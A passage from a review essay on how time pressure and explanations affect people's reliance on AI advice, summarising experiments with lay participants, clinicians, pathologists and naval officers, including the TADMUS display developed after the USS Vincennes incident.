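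Some people overrelied consistently. In the second experiment, those who accepted more bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten too. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half and examined their results on hard puzzles, in which the best medicine was difficult to confirm without checking many others. Among people with timers who saw a mix of formats, the more reliant half scored 55% with advice-first and 70% with decision-first. The less reliant half did about equally well with both and were faster with advice-first.

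A display could therefore ask only some users, on only some cases, to decide first. But the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis with perhaps two dozen people in each half, and the researchers sorted them by how much bad advice they had accepted, which partly determined their scores. Personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who would rely too much on the advice, so a system would have to identify these users from their own records.

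Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations slowed the rise in overreliance, caused some of it or made no difference. The researchers ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results.

### Hotel reviews with and without explanations

An experiment on hotel reviews varied both the explanation and the deadline. About 300 online workers judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw either coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it or a short rationale generated by ChatGPT in January 2025. Under the deadline, participants could earn their bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

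The researchers used two measures of reliance, and a higher score is better on both. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right. Someone who starts out wrong on ten reviews that the AI gets right, and switches on six of them, scores 0.6. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong. Someone who starts out right on five reviews that the AI gets wrong, and keeps four of those answers, scores 0.8.

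Without pressure, people with the written rationale did better on both measures than people who saw only the prediction. The deadline cancelled that benefit.

| Explanation | Switching to right advice under the deadline | Keeping a right answer under the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Fell | Fell |
| Written rationale | Fell | Fell |

With either kind of explanation, the deadline made people worse at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice. They followed less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice.

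The averages suggest that the value of an explanation depends on how much time people have. The researchers fitted one regression for each outcome but did not use these regressions to test this.

| Outcome | Coefficient for pressure | Coefficient for explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to right advice | −0.022 (*p* = 0.078) | −0.008 (*p* = 0.738) |
| Keeping a right answer | −0.043 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.069 (*p* = 0.007) |
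| Overall accuracy | −0.016 (*p* = 0.007) | −0.036 (*p* < 0.001) |

Pressure was associated with lower accuracy and with abandoning more correct answers. The explanation coefficients are harder to interpret. There were three explanation conditions and three pressure conditions (the third kind of pressure was a bonus that people could lose), but each regression has only one coefficient for each factor. The regressions apparently treat each factor's three conditions as steps on a scale, so they can't show which explanation did harm. They also have no term for the interaction between explanation and pressure. The negative coefficient for explanation is also hard to reconcile with the averages, because people given the written rationale were slightly more accurate overall than the other two groups.

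The written rationale was also a poor test of what a good explanation could do. The researchers gave ChatGPT a review and a label, either genuine or deceptive, and asked it to justify the label in under 50 words. ChatGPT could argue for either label, and nothing in the method tied its argument to the reasons for the model's prediction. A typical rationale might be that the review praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks, which is true of many honest reviews. Readers had nothing to check the rationale against, and people do little better than guess at this task on their own.

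At normal reading speed, a 50-word rationale takes about 13 seconds. People took about 30 seconds on average without the deadline and 20 with it, which left a third of the allowed time unused. The alien doctors also finished early, averaging 41 of the suggested 60 seconds in the advice-first condition. A visible clock seems to make people rush even when they have time left, so they may skip a rationale that they could have read before the deadline.

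The threat of losing money had a different effect from the deadline. People who could lose part of their bonus spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, though their overall performance hardly changed. High stakes and short deadlines usually occur together in emergencies, and experiments that vary only the deadline can't show how people respond to both.

### When more time reduces agreement, and when it increases it

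Two experiments seem to disagree about what people do with extra time. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student. They first practised on 15 students and saw the right answers. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, to encourage them to anchor on its predictions. In the test, participants saw the AI's prediction with no explanation and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They couldn't move on early, so answering quickly saved no time.

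For eight of the 36 test students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases in which participants should have known enough to notice the error. People rejected these predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. So few people took part that the size of this increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Extra time helped only where people had the knowledge to use it. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had.

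Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants to solve spatial reasoning problems and estimate how many objects they saw. Participants answered once alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer, with a separate time limit for each stage. Those given longer for the final answer were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of having longer for the first answer depended on the task.

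Anchoring might explain the difference. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's answer first, so with more time they moved further from it. Cao's participants began with their own answer, which they tended to keep, and more time gave them a chance to move towards the AI's.

If that is right, a deadline should increase agreement with wrong advice when people see the advice first and reduce it when they decide first. The alien experiment tested both orders. Overreliance rose with advice-first, as predicted, but it also rose slightly with decision-first, from 0.36 to 0.44. The hotel-review experiment, which used the decision-first order, also had mixed results. Under the deadline, people with explanations switched to right advice less often, as the theory predicts, but they also abandoned right answers more often, which the theory does not predict.

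These exceptions may have arisen because the timers in the alien experiment hurried people through the first answer as well as the second. People are less attached to a hasty answer, and those who suspect that they guessed may readily switch to the AI's. A hasty answer is also more likely to be wrong, and it will sometimes match the AI's mistake by chance. The researchers would count that as overreliance even if the advice had no influence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines this kind of false confirmation in pathology, where a wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human opinion.

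Another explanation, which doesn't involve anchoring, is that more time may help people judge the advice. Rastogi and colleagues measured the effect on advice they had deliberately made wrong, so better judgment meant more disagreement. If the suggestions in Cao's experiment were mostly right, better judgment there would have meant more agreement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use one task in both orders, limit the time for each stage separately, and count right and wrong advice separately, and none of these experiments did all three.

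An experiment without a deadline gives the anchoring account some support. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They followed it less than people who saw it from the start, and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. But sticking to one's own answer against such an accurate AI is often a mistake. These people also rejected more correct advice, and their overall accuracy was no better.

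Letting people ask for the advice also had mixed effects. Those who requested a plain "match" or "mismatch" followed it more than people who saw it automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. Those who requested a similarity score followed the advice less.

Whether the physician sees the recommendation before or after making her own judgment probably matters less than whether she has time to form a real opinion. If she is still undecided when it appears, she is effectively in the same position as a participant in an advice-first experiment, even if the system was designed to let her decide first.

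### A one-word explanation

Rastogi and colleagues then tested their rule of giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low. They recruited 479 people for the same task. The AI used seven facts about each student while participants saw ten, which gave participants something to add. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for each student. The other four saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student, divided among the students in different ways. One of these four groups also saw a label that gave the AI's confidence as "low" or "high".

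The differences appeared mainly where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence label | 43.8% |

The groups in the first and fourth rows both had 25 seconds for these students, which was enough time to solve the problem alone. Seeing a wrong prediction still reduced accuracy by 24 points.

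The label recovered about six of those points and takes almost no time to read. It is only a warning that the case deserves a closer look, with no reason given. But no group saw the label with the same time for every student, so the label might have worked just as well without the extra seconds. Overall accuracy was also about the same in every group, between 61% and 62%, because the doubtful errors were only a small part of the test.

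Allocating time according to the AI's confidence, without telling people why, may have done harm. People in that group agreed with high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups given equal or random amounts of time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its worst advice.

A confidence label reflects only the uncertainty that the system has detected. The girl's false reading of 68 is far below the normal range, so a model that treats it as accurate could be highly confident. The label would then encourage the physician to move on without checking the reading.

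### Four seconds to decide on an attack

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. On each trial, participants read about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure near a target and decided whether to attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds, after which the next trial began. In some blocks of trials, after participants had reviewed the details, an AI recommended what to do without giving reasons.

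The results don't show that people with only four seconds relied more on the AI, although the researchers expected this. Participants attacked in 96% of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it clearly wasn't, and 60% where military advantage conflicted with possible harm to civilians or infrastructure. The paper reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on these figures.

That doesn't rule out overreliance. If the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes recommended holding back, people could have followed it much more often under the four-second limit without changing the total number of attacks. The paper reports how often people attacked, but not how often they agreed with the AI or whether they caught its mistakes.

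Participants felt slightly less responsible when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at an average of 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with four. Time pressure reduced the ratings most in the morally difficult trials. These differences are small, and it isn't clear that they affect what people decide. But people who feel that a decision belongs partly to the machine may have less reason to look for its errors.

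Salatino and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that counted errors directly. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without an automated aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people accepted or rejected advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

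### Results by task and time limit

| Experiment | Time limit | Explanations compared | Result under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien medicines, Swaroop and colleagues | Suggested 60 seconds, not enforced | None; every recommendation had one | More overreliance with advice-first; similar accuracy in less time |
| Hotel reviews (2025) | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | No explanation, highlighted words or written rationale | The benefit of the written rationale disappeared |
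| Student results, first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues | 10 to 25 seconds, fixed | None; prediction only | People rejected fewer wrong predictions |
| Student results, second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues | 10 to 25 seconds, fixed | With or without a confidence label | People with the label and extra time caught more low-confidence errors |
| Spatial reasoning and counting, Cao and colleagues | Separate limits for first and final answers | Not varied | People followed the AI less when they had less time for the final answer |
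| Drone attacks, Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 seconds | None; recommendation only | No reported change in attacks; people felt slightly less responsible |

Only the hotel-review study compared a full explanation with none under a deadline, and its explanations were hard to check. The alien puzzles came with explanations that people could check, but there was no group without them. None of these experiments set a deadline and compared a bare recommendation with one whose rationale exposes errors at a glance, which is the combination that the theory favours. The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues used that kind of rationale but had no time limit.

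Most of the participants were also beginners. Those who played doctors treating aliens had to work out every case from unfamiliar rules, and Swaroop and colleagues point out that this may have kept them thinking carefully in both orders. An experienced physician could make an initial decision faster and notice errors that a beginner would miss. She could also trust a familiar pattern too quickly, but the alien cases were unfamiliar to everyone. The Belgian cadets and officers had relevant training, but their experiment didn't measure whether they caught wrong advice.

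The AI was also wrong unusually often. It failed to give the best answer in 40% of the alien puzzles and was wrong for about 42% of the students in Rastogi's first test. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking. These experiments can't show whether a physician whose system is wrong once in fifty cases, and who has much less reason to check, would still be checking when an error occurred.

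Finally, participants had everything they needed on the screen and could catch an error by rereading the rules or the student's record. The physician has to look away from the display to find the cuff, while people are talking to her and a child is in front of her. Experiments with aliens or hotel reviews cannot measure how likely she is to do that in thirty seconds.

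## Clinicians in simulated and time-limited cases

Experiments with clinicians test people who already make such decisions at work. But clinicians are hard to recruit, so most of these experiments are small. Few have set a tight deadline, and those that did lacked the comparison group needed to measure what an explanation adds to a recommendation.

### How physicians shaped the trauma display

The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues comes closest to the decision about the injured girl. After surveying 19 physicians, they interviewed nine emergency physicians with 3 to 35 years of experience. They asked each one to sketch a display for deciding whether a patient needed blood or neurosurgery, then showed them mock-ups, which the researchers revised as the interviews went on. The final display showed the number and severity of abnormal findings, marked changes in vital signs with colour,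 and included only the injuries that mattered for those two decisions.

The physicians wanted clear advice, but they also wanted to be free to overrule it. One complained that "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the system recommended the treatment. Others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the hospital kept it in the patient's record. Physicians also saw the facts in the information synthesis as a way to understand the recommendation, or to "peek under the hood of the model", as one put it.

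### Accuracy with and without the display

Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six US health systems took part in the experiment. The researchers analysed the decisions of 34 of them, because one had trouble playing the videos. Each participant judged 12 cases based on real patients at a children's hospital. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and the examination findings, which took about 90 seconds on average. Participants could answer at any point during the recording or in the 30 seconds after it. They decided whether each patient needed blood and whether the patient needed neurosurgery, so the 34 participants made 816 decisions.

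Participants had no display for three cases, a display that synthesized information for three, and a display that also gave recommendations for six. The facts appeared on the display as the voice reported them. The recommendations and estimated risks appeared only after the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI and assigned each participant nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

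| Display | Correct, if final answer came during the report | Correct, if final answer came after the report | Odds of a correct decision, relative to no display (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | 1 |
| Information synthesis | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Only the combined display was significantly better than no display (*p* = 0.01), and the same was true for borderline decisions alone. But the combined display did not differ significantly from information synthesis alone (*p* = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a recommendation improved decisions. The experiment also included twice as many decisions with the combined display as with information synthesis alone, which made a benefit from the combined display easier to detect.

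Neither display changed how long people took to decide. Participants ran out of time in eight of the 816 decisions, and they gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings. They later changed their answers in 11% of decisions. This fits Klein's account of how experienced people decide. A recommendation given at the end of the report therefore usually reached people who had already made up their minds.

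### How often the recommendation changed an answer

In 134 of the 408 decisions made with the combined display, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so only the other 274 show how they reacted to it.

| Situation when the recommendation appeared | Decisions | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| They had answered wrongly and the recommendation was right | 66 | Switched to the right answer 15 times (23%) |
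| They had answered correctly and the recommendation was wrong | 31 | Kept the right answer 29 times (94%) |

These clinicians were hard to mislead but also hard to correct. At most eight new errors followed a wrong recommendation: two switches to a wrong answer, and six wrong first answers from people who had not yet decided. Wrong recommendations may also have discouraged participants from reconsidering in the 26 decisions where they had already given the same wrong answer as the system.

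It is unclear why the combined display helped. If people had gained mainly by following the advice, they should have been more accurate when it was right, but accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider, which could help even when the recommendation was wrong. However, people who settled on an answer during the report were also more accurate with the combined display than with the facts alone (64% and 55%), although the two displays were identical until the report ended. Part of that gap arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer are not counted in this group, and the rest may be chance.

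No group saw a recommendation without the facts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the facts helped people judge the recommendation.

### A split in opinion

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found it useful when the system disagreed, even if it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". The surgeon trusted colleagues because of their training, but didn't know how the AI was trained. One surgical resident expected to find it harder to go against the system with a real patient, assuming its developers had trained it to the best standard.

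A split like this could cause problems in a trauma room, where several people see the same screen. Some participants worried that a leader who overruled the recommendation would lose the trust of the team. The experiment tested people individually, so it can't show how often that would happen.

Participants had fewer concerns about the information synthesis, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that people may examine a selection of facts less critically than a recommendation. Their own display marked abnormal findings but did not show which information the team had yet to collect, and they suggest adding this. In the girl's case, the display could show that nobody had repeated the blood-pressure reading, which would give the physician a reason to repeat it even if the system had no information about the cuff.

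### Explanations did not make doctors follow advice more

Two experiments compared the same advice with and without an explanation. In the first, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care physicians in Vienna assessed 59 critically ill patients from their paper records. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and revised their own. They then chose between intensive and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had left too few beds.

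The physicians had four hours for all the patients, or an average of about four minutes each. The time pressure was fairly mild, since half of them finished in under three hours. They believed they were working with two AI systems, but both gave the same prepared estimates. One also displayed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. The researchers had invented some of the factors and generated all the values at random.

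The chart made no significant difference to how far physicians moved towards the advice. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it (*p* = 0.115). Physicians didn't change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway towards the advice.

Physicians questioned some of the factors in the chart, which Laxar and colleagues think made them more sceptical of the advice. Scepticism was the right reaction, because the chart was meaningless. Yet when asked months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave the one with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. The experiment didn't test whether physicians caught wrong estimates or what effect an accurate explanation would have had.

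The second experiment used explanations from a working model. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to review real records of patients with sepsis and choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors had no help for some patients, and for others they saw what doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

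The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It could help a doctor see why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not whether the dose was suitable.

When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those that doctors chose without help. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85. The results for the vasopressor were equally close. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, though the paper mentions no time limit.

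Some doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. They rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a reliable way to evaluate explanations. Nobody knows the best doses for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's influence was good or bad.

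Nagendran and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which some advice was known to be wrong. In a 2021 study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. In another 2021 study, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. A 2023 experiment with chest X-rays was more encouraging, though it doesn't show that physicians would catch wrong advice. Explanations of correct advice improved the accuracy of physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays, but not of those who were.

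### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

A doctor's final decision doesn't show whether the doctor checked the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of AI-assisted X-ray reading, therefore recommends recording where people look as well as what they decide. The prescribing study recorded both in a simulated intensive-care room with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

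In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, with no time limit. They examined each patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors could then change their doses, and had to say whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

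The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). Including doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the first figure to 92%, though there may be no time to ask under a short deadline. Junior doctors asked for a senior opinion much more often (70%) than senior doctors did (28%).

The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations:

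- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the system
- how the system expected the dose to change the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five pieces of patient data that had influenced the system most
- the three past cases that had influenced it most during training

Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. Festor and colleagues found no clear difference, but 19 doctors were too few to rule one out. They also report that doctors didn't look at the monitor or chart any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

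This is weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when they most need them, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Reading them closely would not have exposed the error. The doctors had also just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could recognise an extreme dose by comparing it with their own, without going back to the evidence. An error in the evidence itself, such as the injured girl's false blood-pressure reading, would be harder to recognise.

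The eye-tracking results are another reason to doubt what clinicians say helps them. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one.

### Quick agreement and slow disagreement

Decision time can also suggest whether clinicians check a recommendation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) recorded how long 23 healthcare professionals took to decide whether to admit invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. Participants worked online with no time limit. For the first five patients, they saw a real model's recommendation and a severity score. For the next five, they also saw a chart of the factors behind the score and a plot comparing the patient with earlier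 ones.

| Median time per patient | Agreed with the model | Disagreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

When given an explanation, people took significantly longer to disagree with the recommendation than to agree with it (*p* < 0.001). They also agreed significantly faster than when they had no explanation (*p* = 0.04). Disagreeing took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without one, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.17), and neither was the difference in total time.

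Wysocki and colleagues interpret the quick agreement as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An explanation that matched a clinician's view may have reassured them enough to stop checking, while one that didn't may have made them think harder. If so, explanations lead clinicians to check mainly when they disagree with the system, and not when both have made the same mistake.

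These findings could have simpler causes, however. The cases with explanations always came second, so people may have become faster with practice or lost interest. People also tend to agree quickly on easy cases, whatever they think of the explanation. The result for faster agreement is only just significant, and the test doesn't account for each person having made several decisions.

Two of the ten recommendations were deliberately wrong. The model judged only how severe the COVID-19 was likely to be, and recommended sending home two patients who needed to stay in hospital because of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 followed it when it came with one. A difference of four people between two different patients is weak evidence that the explanation helped.

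The explanation also couldn't show the real problem, because it charted only the factors the model used. One patient had failing kidneys and a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy, which the model hadn't been built to consider.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

The clearest comparison of clinicians with and without a short deadline comes from pathology. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model. The model's estimates were accurate for about half of the images. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

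The AI gave only a percentage, so the experiment tested advice without an explanation. It can't show whether an explanation would have protected the experts or whether they would have had time to read one.

On average, the AI's help brought estimates closer to the truth. Without AI, the countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown (0.55 compared with 0.49, on a measure similar to weight of advice).

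The researchers then checked whether estimates were on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. They counted an expert as misled if the expert's estimate moved from the correct side to the wrong side after wrong advice.

| Misled experts | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those estimates | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

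Time pressure therefore made no difference to how often wrong advice misled the experts, but when they were misled, their errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. The researchers did not test this difference in size, and it could easily be due to chance because the 19 estimates in each group varied so widely.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the advice was right, so it understates the risk when the advice is wrong. But some of the changes it includes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because pathologists may not give the same answer when they see an image again after two weeks. Right advice also corrected 29 estimates that had been on the wrong side of the threshold. Although the advice reduced the average error, there were slightly more new mistakes at the threshold (38) than corrections (29).

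*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses the same design to examine cases in which the expert and the AI made similar mistakes. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's own mistaken one, the more the expert's final answer followed the AI. The researchers expected a deadline to strengthen this false confirmation, but the deadline seemed to weaken it, even though experts under time pressure relied more on the AI overall. One possible reason is that people in a hurry use the advice more uniformly, because they have less time to compare it with their own view.

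False confirmation may be a larger problem than advice that leads physicians to abandon a right answer. The same paper describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. A decision-first procedure doesn't protect against this, because the physician has already made the mistake when the advice confirms it.

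### The formats clinicians prefer

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, to compare three kinds of explanation. Each clinician reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients, and for every patient saw a prediction of whether they needed a hospital bed, along with all three kinds of explanation. The first was a chart that ranked each factor by how much it had pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. The second was a decision tree, a flowchart of if-then rules. The third was a network of linked probabilities.

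Clinicians preferred the chart overall and rated it the easiest to understand and the most helpful for deciding. Infectious-disease specialists chose it for 72% of patients, while emergency physicians chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%. One emergency physician liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency staff have already memorised.

Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers time them. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the chart, 20 to 30 on the network and more than 30 on the tree. Talking slows people down, but the order suggests that in a thirty-second decision, only the chart would leave much time for anything else.

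The clinicians knew that some predictions would be wrong, but they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Half were wrong, so the clinicians must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. All the right predictions came first, which may have encouraged them to trust the system. The wrong ones also seemed to involve harder cases, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best choice.

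The clinicians gave their verdict on each prediction only after seeing all three explanations, and no group saw a prediction without an explanation, so the study doesn't show that the popular chart caused more overreliance than the tree. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the tree might encourage more critical thought because it takes more effort to read. They recommend testing this by asking for a decision before and after showing each format.

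## Officers and operators in simulated command tasks

Officers defending a warship may have to watch many aircraft and ships at once and decide within minutes whether to attack one. Navies and air forces rehearse such decisions in simulators, where researchers can test displays on trained people under realistic pressure.

### The USS Vincennes and the TADMUS programme

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, after the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The ship was fighting other vessels at the time, and the airliner was destroyed seven minutes after take-off. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, quote the official investigation's view that operators had unconsciously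 distorted the data to fit a scenario they already expected.

A year earlier, the commander of another American ship, the USS Stark, had made the opposite mistake. He judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and its attack killed members of his crew. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), the two disasters led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

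An unknown aircraft is hard to judge because even an officer with complete data would have to weigh about twelve variables, few of them conclusive. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude may be taking aim or may have an ordinary reason. One who ignores radio warnings may be attacking, trying to provoke the ship, or flying without a radio that can receive them.

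The programme's first experiments showed how experienced officers went wrong with the Navy's existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 (contacts are aircraft or vessels detected by sensors). Officers also remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and some kept their first judgment of a contact whatever they learned later. Most of the time they worked by recognition, as Klein's fire commanders did. In an analysis of their work, 87% of the exchanges of information used to assess a situation were classed as matching events to past experience, and another 12% as building a story to explain facts that didn't fit together.

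### The prototype display

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a six-module display for the two officers who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Officers who had tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to attack, so the designers kept it available.

| Module | What it showed |
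|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected contact's range, course, speed and altitude, and whether the system considered it a threat |
| Track history | The contact's path so far, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Each planned action as a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work |
| Basis for assessment | The evidence for and against a reading of the contact, and the assumptions behind it |
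| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing which measurements fitted a typical threat |
| Priority list and alerts | All the important contacts in order of urgency, with the next action for each |

The top half of the screen held the first three modules, which the designers meant for a quick decision on whether to shoot. With the track history, an officer could see at a glance that an aircraft had been climbing for two minutes, instead of having to remember its earlier altitude and compare it with the present one.

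The response manager showed an instruction together with the reason for it. A bar might display an instruction to jam the contact's radar, while a moving pointer showed that the contact had just come within effective jamming range. The researchers added this module because most mistakes in earlier experiments were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time.

The basis for assessment module came closest to a written rationale. The officer chose one of three readings (potential threat, non-threat or unknown), and the module listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it. The module used the same data as the system's own assessment.

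Suppose, for example, that an aircraft is approaching the ship at 12,000 feet and doesn't answer the radio. Its course and silence are evidence for "potential threat", while its steady climb and position in a commercial air corridor are evidence against. To judge it a potential threat, the officer has to assume that it carries a weapon and that the pilot has heard the warnings. For "non-threat", the same evidence counts the opposite way, and the officer has to assume that the pilot can't hear the warnings.

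Officers could also use the assumptions to decide what to do next. If the threat assessment depends on the aircraft carrying a weapon, for example, the officer can send a friendly aircraft to check.

### The test with eight teams

Eight experienced teams tried the prototype in a land-based simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the Navy's normal displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios packed many contacts into a short time, and several were highly ambiguous.

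Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario, teams did about as well without it, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. With the prototype, they were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat. They spent less time passing sensor readings to one another because the two officers could read many of them on the screen.

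Morrison and colleagues measured whether teams noticed threats and defended themselves, which the crew of the Stark failed to do. They do not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams attacked, as the Vincennes did. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding such attacks, but clinicians in the previous experiments also gave good ratings to explanations they barely used.

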